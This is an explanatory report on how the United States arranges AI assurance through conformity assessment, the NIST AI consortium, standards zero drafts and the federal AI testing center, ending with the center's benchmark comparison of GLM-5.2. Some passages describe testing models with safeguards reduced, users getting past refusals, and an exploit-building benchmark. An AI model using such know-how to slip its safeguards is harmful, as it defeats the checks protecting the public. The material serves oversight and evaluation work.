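# How the United States Relies on Consortia and Private Evaluators for AI Assurance

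## What AI assurance is and who can provide it

AI assurance means gathering evidence about whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, meets stated criteria, and reporting the result to people or organizations that will rely on it. These may include a hospital buying software, an insurer pricing a policy, or an official worried about how a new model could be misused. They usually cannot examine the system themselves, and although the developer can, it also wants to sell the product.

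The United States has no federal regulator that provides AI assurance, and its government has mostly not tried to build an industry to provide it. Federal officials have convened companies in a consortium, signed voluntary testing agreements with developers and, in September 2026, obtained an accord under which six companies hire outside auditors. Private evaluators do much of the checking. These are non-government bodies, commercial or non-profit, that evaluate or audit another organization's AI. The arrangement has precedents, as American agencies have long relied on private testers for electrical equipment, toys and radios.

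### Evaluations, audits and certificates

Most of the vocabulary of AI assurance comes from conformity assessment, the older field of checking products and organizations against standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international glossary, defines it as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled. The requirements matter as much as the demonstration. Suppose, for example, that a developer claims its new chatbot gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

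An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might, for example, put several hundred virology questions to the chatbot and score the answers. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Carnahan and Phelps (2018) distinguish testing from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements. Before anyone can make that statement about the chatbot, somebody has to decide what score would be too high.

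An audit examines whether a company's controls and claims meet stated criteria. The auditors might read the developer's test records, check whether staff ran the virology test before release as the company promised in its policy, and find out who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They may draw on evaluations, but they may also fault a company whose model did well on every test, for instance for not keeping proper records.

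Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, company or person meets a standard. When a developer makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent and impartial enough to test, audit or certify others. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the international standard that applies to them, though Carnahan and Phelps add that staff from similar organizations sometimes assess them as well.

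A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. A buyer couldn't tell from that certificate whether the whole pot is safe. An AI certificate would be incomplete in the same way if it covered a model's answers in conversation but not what the model does when it can run software.

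### Who does the checking

A developer that tests its own model performs a first-party check. A customer, or someone acting for customers, performs a second-party check, and ISO/IEC include government purchasers and consumer-protection regulators in this group. A third-party check comes from a body independent of the provider and with no interest in using the product. NIST has also described government separately, as a fourth party. *Learn the Basics*, an archived NIST page, gives government "a unique role" where regulation applies.

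ISO/IEC count a consultant's work as the developer's own if the consultant works on the developer's behalf and under its control, so hiring an outsider does not by itself produce a third-party check. This matters for AI because outside testers often work at the developer's invitation and on terms it has set. The glossary also defines independence fairly narrowly, as freedom from another organization's control or authority. A wider definition is more useful for AI evaluators, one that requires freedom from financial, contractual or personal ties that could change the findings. An evaluator that takes no orders from a developer but earns most of its income from that developer would meet the glossary's definition but might not meet the wider one.

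According to Carnahan and Phelps, self-declaration generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where the authorities can punish a false declaration or pull the product from sale. The most capable AI models fit that description poorly, because some of the harms they could cause are severe and nobody can recall the copies of a model once a company has published its weights.

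Four questions bring out the differences between one assurance arrangement and another:

- Who sets the criteria?
- Who does the checking?
- Who pays?
- What follows from a bad result?

The answers affect one another. If a company writes its own criteria, even an honest auditor can only confirm that the company met them, however weak they are. If the company also pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives to them. A bad result might lead to a ban on sale, a lost contract or bad publicity, or it might have no consequences if the company's contract with the auditor lets it keep the report private.

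### Private standards in American law

The US government has long preferred to take its criteria from standards written outside government. In the 1980s the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, began steering them away from writing their own technical standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed on 7 March 1996, continued this policy. The Department of Energy's short account of the law, which has the same title, describes a shift from "a developer of internal standards to a customer of external standards".

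Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which are private organizations in which companies, users and experts agree on specifications. An agency may depart from this rule if the private standard conflicts with the law or is impractical. If it does, its head must send an explanation to OMB, which reports these explanations to Congress every year.

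That duty covers standards. For testing and certification, Congress gave NIST a milder, coordinating role. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* directs the agency to coordinate public conformity assessment with private activity and remove "unnecessary duplication and complexity". NIST is a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, not a regulator. It can publish guidance, develop test methods and convene meetings. Its coordinating role does not let it order a company to hand over a product, fine the company or stop a sale.

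Other agencies do have such powers, and several rely on private evaluators. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which requires certain radio transmitters to be certified by private bodies and makes those bodies re-test products already on the market. The Consumer Product Safety Commission calls for independent testing of children's products, backed by penalties and recalls. There are exceptions, such as the Department of Agriculture, which inspects meat and poultry itself.

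### A worked example: certifying an electrical product

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, runs one of the clearest versions of this system. Its rules for private laboratories date from 1988, and it recognized the first laboratory in 1989.

OSHA's authority extends only to employers, so it cannot require a company that makes electric fans for warehouses to have them tested. The duty falls on the warehouse. Under *Subpart S—Electrical* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, electrical equipment within the rules is acceptable only if it is "approved", usually through certification by a laboratory that OSHA has recognized. The manufacturer therefore needs a laboratory to certify its fans for these customers.

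The laboratory must already have qualified under the eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*. This requires an applicant to prove that it has the testing equipment, trained staff and written procedures for the tests in question, and that it is "completely independent" of the employers who must use the tested equipment and of the firms that make or sell it. OSHA staff generally visit the laboratory. The agency then publishes a preliminary finding, takes public comments for at least 30 days and publishes its decision. Initial recognition lasts five years. Recognition covers only particular test standards and sites, and the laboratory pays fees that reflect OSHA's full costs.

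Outside organizations write the tests. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* names the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the American Society for Testing and Materials, both private, among the publishers of suitable standards. OSHA's regulation defines which standards are suitable. Ordinarily, the standards body must have given industry, users, consumers and government a say in the drafting. A laboratory needs OSHA's agreement before using any other test.

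The fan maker then asks one or more laboratories for a price and a timetable, and sends in documents and samples. OSHA takes no part in this and need not know about it. The laboratory tests the fan against the standard. If the fan passes, the laboratory certifies it and authorizes the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on the product. Laboratory staff must then inspect production at the factory, since a good sample is little evidence that later fans will be good, and check in the field for misuse of the mark.

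The government enforces the approval requirement. An OSHA inspector visiting the warehouse can look for the mark, and the agency can cite and penalize the employer if the fan lacks approval. OSHA also audits the laboratories. It can revoke a laboratory's recognition after giving it a chance to correct its faults and, if the laboratory requests one, a hearing before an administrative law judge. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports that Applied Research Laboratories lost its recognition this way.

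In this chain, the government legally requires the use of approved equipment, recognizes and audits laboratories, and imposes penalties. Private bodies write the standards, run the tests, license the mark and visit the factories, and a private company pays for this work.

A laboratory could gain business by being lenient, because its client is the company whose product it judges. OSHA treats all laboratories recognized for the same standard as capable of applying it, so a manufacturer is free to choose among them on price and speed. The main restraint is that leniency puts a laboratory's recognition at risk, and without recognition its certificates no longer satisfy OSHA's rules. If a laboratory wants to change a pass mark, it must also notify OSHA, certify that the revised standard is at least as effective as the old one, and supply the data.

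The method also applies well beyond electrical goods. OSHA requires laboratory approval for 39 types of product, and its list of the relevant rules covers products such as fire doors and industrial trucks. If no laboratory certifies a certain kind of electrical equipment, another federal agency or the local authority that enforces the electrical code may inspect it instead. For custom-made equipment, the manufacturer's own test data can be enough if the employer keeps the data for OSHA to see.

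### Federal AI policy from July 2023 to January 2025

In mid-2023, outside testers were evaluating AI, but very few public institutions, rules or standards supported their work. No federal agency recognized AI evaluators the way OSHA recognizes laboratories, no general federal rule required anyone to use a certified model, and evaluators had no settled tests to apply.

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, which it announced on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, calls for "internal and external red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. The companies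 agreed to draw on independent experts and give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run, and to reward outsiders who found flaws.

Outside testing was therefore part of federal AI policy from the start, but with few requirements. The commitments listed topics to test but set no pass mark. Each company would design its own testing regime and choose its own experts, and where those experts worked under its control, ISO/IEC would class the result as a first-party check. The commitments included no rule on who should pay the testers and no penalty for a bad result. Those concerning particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market,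 so they did not cover the products people were already using.

The White House called the commitments a first step toward "binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further. It directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Two of these actions directly concern assurance (Federal Register, 2023). Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on guidance and benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities". He also told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training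 plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team results.

For that second measure, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Unlike the July commitments, this duty was mandatory, but the provision did not require developers to hire an outside tester or reach any particular score.

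In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, addressed the lack of a way to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. It recommended independent evaluations of AI systems and urged the federal government to work with stakeholders on guidelines for audits and auditors. These recommendations did not create an equivalent of OSHA's laboratory program.

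President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda in total. This ended the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty. It did not cancel the companies' July 2023 commitments, which were never based on the order, or NIST's coordinating role, which was based on statute. In a further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to draw up their own AI action plan.

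## The NIST AI consortium, 2023 to 2026

Biden's executive order gave NIST new work on AI testing, and the agency sought help from outside government. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of organizations that would work with its staff on ways to measure AI. NIST named the consortium after the AI Safety Institute, its new unit for testing advanced AI. The consortium continued after the order ended, and in May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its purpose.

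### How an organization joins

NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), described the consortium as a place to exchange knowledge, carry out joint research and try out "test systems and prototypes" to learn how to measure AI better. It listed nine tasks, most of which involved writing guidance. Members would work on, among other things, benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, red-teaming methods, tools for authenticating digital content and criteria for AI workers' skills.

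An organization applies by sending a letter of interest that describes the role it wants to play, the expertise it offers, and the data, products or services it would use. Applicants should leave out proprietary information, because NIST does not treat the letters as confidential. The agency selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST's July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* adds that staff screen every applicant. Foreign organizations may apply, but individuals cannot join in their own right.

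A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory works with outside partners. Organizations that cannot legally sign a CRADA may be able to join under a different agreement. Members contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure, or space for meetings and visiting researchers. For example, a university might send a specialist in psychometrics, the science of designing tests of human abilities, and a developer might supply a model for trials. Each CRADA names everyone who takes part for that member, even briefly or informally, and NIST must amend the contract before anyone else can start.

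The CRADA, rather than the notice, covers who owns the results, and NIST provides the CRADA template only to qualifying applicants. The notice cites the federal law on CRADAs (15 U.S.C. § 3710a), which sets some limits. A laboratory may give its partners staff time, equipment and intellectual property, but no money. A company may keep the rights to its employees' inventions, normally in exchange for licensing them to the government. The laboratory must protect a partner's trade secrets, and it may withhold commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years.

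Membership does not carry NIST's endorsement. The amended CRADA of 2026 allows members one short public statement about the consortium, which includes the words "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members may repost NIST's announcements, but NIST tells them to make no further public statements and to send any planned opinion article to its staff for clearance. These rules stop a company from using its membership to advertise its chatbot, but they also stop members from speaking freely about what the consortium does.

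### Members and early working groups

The consortium began work in January 2024 and launched publicly on 8 February, when NIST (2024) quoted its director, Laurie Locascio, on the importance of bringing together industry, academia, civil society and government. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports about 200 member organizations at the launch and about 280 by May 2026.

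Members include state and local governments, nonprofits and large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site covering government technology. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also lists startups and academics in its summary of the launch announcement. The membership total counts each organization once, regardless of how many people it sends or how much work it does.

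Longterm Wiki reports that the consortium's early work covered capability evaluations, red-teaming, risk management, safety and security, and the watermarking of synthetic content. The consortium also had a group on chemical and biological security. This program closely followed Biden's order, and NIST had described the consortium as serving the order's priorities. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the consortium lost the policy it was meant to carry out but kept its legal basis, because NIST had founded it under existing statutes.

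### The relaunch of May 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST published a new Federal Register notice that based the consortium's work on a 2020 AI law, an executive order that Trump signed in January 2025, and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which had called for NIST to convene the group (NIST, 2026). NIST said the consortium would now focus on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. In its press release, it added that members would help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote American AI technology.

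The consortium now has a stated interest in promoting American technology, which could conflict with its measurement work. A good test might show that an American model performs worse than a foreign one. NIST has not explained how the task groups should handle such a conflict.

The list of expertise that NIST wants from members has changed too. In 2023 it had 17 entries. By October 2026, NIST had dropped seven of them: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, socio-technical methods, and teamwork between humans and AI. It had added one, security vulnerabilities. The change in vocabulary probably overstates the change in the work, since several of the six new task groups still deal with risks:

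- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft Task Group is working toward a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity Task Group supports a tool kit for NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program. Annotation generally means labeling material, such as a chatbot's answers, so that researchers can count and compare the problems in it.
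- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which are most pressing.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations Group, or BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, with the aim of making language models usable for intelligence analysis.
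- The AI Documentation Cards Task Group writes templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests that people run on them.
- The Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares ways of measuring AI that bear on those two fields.

Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must accept the new direction. NIST wrote in the Federal Register that members "may be asked" to sign an amendment to their CRADAs, but said in a press release the same day that they must sign. By late July, it had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements. New organizations can apply at any time. NIST planned to start its first review of applicants within 60 days of the notice and expects to hold reviews about twice a year.

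NIST's accounts differ on how active the consortium was before the relaunch. NIST described the consortium's research as ongoing in the notice, but in the FAQ it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped.

The consortium kept its new name when the administration changed its AI vocabulary again in the autumn. On 29 September, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Federal agencies now use the term for AI in general, including systems far less capable than people. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, appears as CAISSI in NIST's November announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). On the consortium's application page, updated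 on 20 October, NIST writes of "a measurement science for super intelligence" but still calls the group the NIST AI Consortium.

### What the consortium has produced

Outsiders can trace very little to the consortium. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In the founding notice, however, NIST had promised that the work would be "open and transparent". The application page still has a shorter version of that sentence, without those words. According to the page, members will receive the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

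The consortium's clearest public link is to NIST's "zero drafts", which are full proposals for technical standards that NIST writes with outside help and then hands to a private standards body. Dunietz's slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, list the consortium as one of four sources of input, along with emails from the public, listening sessions hosted by outside organizations, and a separate working group that coordinates AI standards. None of this material shows which ideas came from which source.

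By the end of July 2026, the project had produced outlines on two topics and the full text of one draft. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates that companies can fill in to describe a dataset or model to the public. It also advises companies on how to organize the work and discusses the tradeoffs. For example, details of a model's test results can help a customer choose a suitable product but can also help someone planning to misuse it.

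Some of NIST's other work on evaluation could easily be mistaken for the consortium's. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for example, describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment of an AI system. It overlaps with much of the work of the consortium's first task group, but NIST's announcement does not credit the consortium.

### The path of one zero draft

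The draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) shows how members' input is supposed to become a standard. The project began in March 2025 in response to two requests NIST had heard repeatedly, to produce AI standards quickly and to involve a wider range of experts in writing them. These goals conflict because a larger group usually takes longer to agree, so NIST chose to collect opinions and write a thorough draft before formal negotiations began.

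NIST offered four topics and chose two after hearing from outsiders. When the project started, ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) listed one of the topics as "methods and metrics" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The plan had become less ambitious by July, when NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposed a general framework that would not prescribe particular methods, on the grounds that the field was changing too fast to standardize them.

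Much of the outline defines terms. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that summarizes patients' notes. In NIST's scheme, evaluation is the broad term for judging the system against documented criteria. Verification checks whether the supplier built what the specification required. Validation checks whether the product meets this hospital's needs. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure, such as scoring the system's summaries of a fixed set of notes. The product could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, the specification omitted the abbreviations that the hospital's nurses use.

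These distinctions would help a buyer read an evaluator's report, since people in the field use words like "red-teaming" in conflicting ways. The outline also warns that many results only indicate how likely a behavior is, that they can go out of date, and that a component that works well alone may behave differently once people use the whole system. NIST therefore wants reports to state what the evaluators could not measure and how uncertain their findings are. It also plans guidance on giving assessors enough resources and independence. The outline has no pass marks, and NIST does not plan to add any.

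NIST asked for comments on the draft by 12 September 2025. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, praised the process for grounding voluntary standards in industry expertise. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, objected that AI evaluation extends beyond TEVV to include work such as benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The consortium had no task group on the draft until its relaunch in May 2026.

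NIST still has to write the full text, publish it and revise it after more comments. It will then submit the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If INCITS/AI supports the draft, the committee can propose it to SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, its members will negotiate the text as they would any other. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than a typical contributor, so the final standard could differ a good deal from what consortium members suggested.

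No standards body had used the TEVV draft by the summer of 2026. On 30 July, 16 months after the project began, NIST's project page still had only the outline. The documentation draft was further along. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), it was the first document the pilot had released as a full draft, and comments were open until 16 September. It too has to go through INCITS/AI and SC 42. The method was meant to speed up standards but has so far been slow, although the harder test will be whether SC 42 moves faster when it starts with a complete text.

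### Whether this counts as assurance

The consortium does not itself provide assurance, because it has no findings to report on any particular system or company. Members may try out prototypes together to improve measurement, but NIST rules out evaluations of commercial products. A hospital that wants to know whether its note-summarizing system is safe will therefore not get an answer from the consortium.

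The consortium could still make assurance easier. The laboratories that OSHA recognizes use tests that standards bodies have already written. AI evaluators have few such tests, and two firms that examine the same model may use the same word for different measurements. Shared definitions would at least let a buyer compare their reports.

The documentation draft goes further because it contains checkable requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that a company may claim to conform only if its documents meet every provision marked "shall". An auditor could compare a developer's published description of a model with the template and report which required fields are missing. That would provide modest assurance. But the draft is voluntary, requires no outside check and sets no penalty for a false claim. A developer could also fill in every field truthfully and still release a dangerous model.

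The consortium therefore contributes to only one part of an assurance system, the criteria, and other bodies are free to change or ignore its suggestions. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which also brings companies together around AI testing, offers them software for running tests. NIST's consortium has not released a comparable public tool.

### The influence of large developers

Critics of such groups worry that AI companies will help design the tests used to evaluate them. A large AI developer can afford to send several employees to a long series of meetings, and it owns models that other members may need for their research. It also has a reason to favor criteria that its products already meet. The CRADA rules may increase large developers' advantage over small nonprofits, which must fund their own staff because NIST cannot pay its partners.

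NIST has said openly that it wants to work closely with industry. In ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023), Jacob Taylor, then a senior adviser at the agency, said NIST was responsible for "helping industry understand how to manage the risks" of AI products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised NIST for bringing government and industry together to "co-develop these pre-standards".

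The usual reply is that measurement would be worse without the developers. They know how they trained their models, where their own tests have failed and what safeguards their products have. Without that knowledge, outsiders writing a standard might ask for information that nobody records or tests that nobody can run. Developers also do not control who else takes part. Any organization with relevant expertise can apply to join the consortium, and people outside it can comment on the zero drafts. Companies will have a large say anyway once a draft reaches a standards body, so NIST's process may include people who would otherwise have no say.

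The documentation draft was originally to cover "system and data characteristics", but by September 2025 NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had narrowed its scope to datasets and models. Here, "model" means only the architecture and trained parameters, so the templates leave out the filters, user interfaces and other software that surround a model in a finished product. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from the way these parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group asked NIST to recognize the importance of documenting whole systems and to commit to covering them in future.

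The narrower scope suits developers, who have less to disclose. Amironesei and Dunietz write that they left whole systems to future work because they found little literature on documenting them and no principled way to include some components but not others. That explanation is plausible, and the consortium's task group on documentation does have whole systems in its remit. Amironesei and Dunietz also write that the demand for standard documentation came "most notably from industry", which wanted to save time and effort. Companies evidently helped put the topic on the agenda, but this does not establish that they decided what the draft would leave out.

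Better evidence would include records of who attended meetings, who led each task group, and whose suggestions changed a text. For the zero drafts, a researcher could gather some of this evidence by comparing successive versions with the written comments, which NIST treats as public records. The consortium's internal discussions are harder to study because NIST has kept its meeting records private and restricts what members may say about the meetings.

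## The federal testing center and its agreements with developers

NIST rules out product evaluations in the consortium, but it runs a small center that evaluates advanced AI models, often before their public release. The center has had three names since 2023. Its access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It publishes far more about Chinese models than about American ones.

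### Three names for one center

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk says the institute's mission was to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including by evaluating advanced models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit them because it was part of NIST, which is not a regulator.

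CAISI received six tasks:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- assess American and rival AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
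- look for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that an attacker can trigger;
- develop evaluation methods and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent the United States abroad, where it should oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seek American dominance of AI standards.

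Much of the testing work carried over from the institute, which already had voluntary agreements with developers and worked with other agencies on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The main loss was the institute's broader purpose. In 2024 it had described its concerns as national security and public safety, whereas Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security. A chatbot that gives patients bad medical advice would have fitted the old mission better than the new one. The tasks of studying foreign competitors and resisting foreign regulation also gave the center a commercial role.

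The next change was almost entirely in vocabulary. The September 2026 order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It also gave President Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI".

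By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks in nearly the same words. Apart from the use of "SI", the only noticeable edit is the removal of two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

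### What developers agreed to

The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, though the description fits Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Nextgov/FCW instead identified the three new companies as the ones that had renegotiated.

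These companies give the center access to new models before public launch, and they frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these versions because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model refuses to write a computer virus, testers learn something about its safeguards but not whether it could write one for a user who got past them.

A model with "reduced" safeguards can still have many of them in place. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, and others come from training the model to refuse. For the comparisons in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the external safeguards turned off but the trained ones still in place. They used these models through cloud services, so they did not need a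 copy of the weights.

CAISI staff then run the evaluations, sometimes with experts from other agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when the test questions would be dangerous to reveal, as good questions about nuclear weapons might be. The center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so classified work presumably relies heavily on agencies with more classified material and the facilities to handle it.

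It is less clear what happens to the results. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. The center may test a model again after launch. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released.

If the testers find a serious problem, the developer decides what to do about it. Like the rest of NIST, the center has no power to demand a model, delay a launch or impose a fine. NIST's announcement left out several terms that would help an outsider judge the agreements, including how much time the testers get, whether a developer must submit every major model, and who decides what to publish. Testing time matters because testers with three days to examine a model would probably miss problems they would find in three months.

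### Help from other agencies and outside groups

The center does not have all the expertise it needs. On 20 November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

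The taskforce's members lend experts and technical facilities, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A Commerce employee who knows how to test a language model might work with a weapons scientist who can tell whether its answers are right. The taskforce continued after the change of administration and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

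In March 2026 CAISI also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing across organizational boundaries. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will research ways to run evaluations while keeping the data, the model or the test confidential, using OpenMined's PySyft software among other tools. A hospital, for example, may be unable to share patient records with an AI developer, the developer may refuse to share its model, and the evaluator may want to keep its questions secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

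The OpenMined work is research into methods and doesn't give the center the right to test any developer's model. If it succeeds, it could remove one of the more legitimate reasons developers have for refusing an evaluation. NIST hopes to use the results in voluntary standards and in studies of how AI affects workers' productivity.

Private companies have also begun to supply tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company meant the benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

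### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the best view of how the center works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST released the findings on 17 July, according to *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

CAISI's staff downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, so they did not need the developer's help. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its customers, and they used Z.ai's recommended settings. To check their setup, they repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and reproduced its results.

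They then compared GLM-5.2 with American and Chinese models on nine capability benchmarks. The table gives the results, as percentages, for GLM-5.2 and three American models on seven of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | Attack flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
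| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve school contest mathematics | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

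The last two rows are nearly useless for ranking these models because all four get almost everything right, but the harder tests show clearer differences. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 41 flaws, and the score is the share of 16 possible milestones reached across them, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview reached more than two and a half times as many milestones as GLM-5.2.

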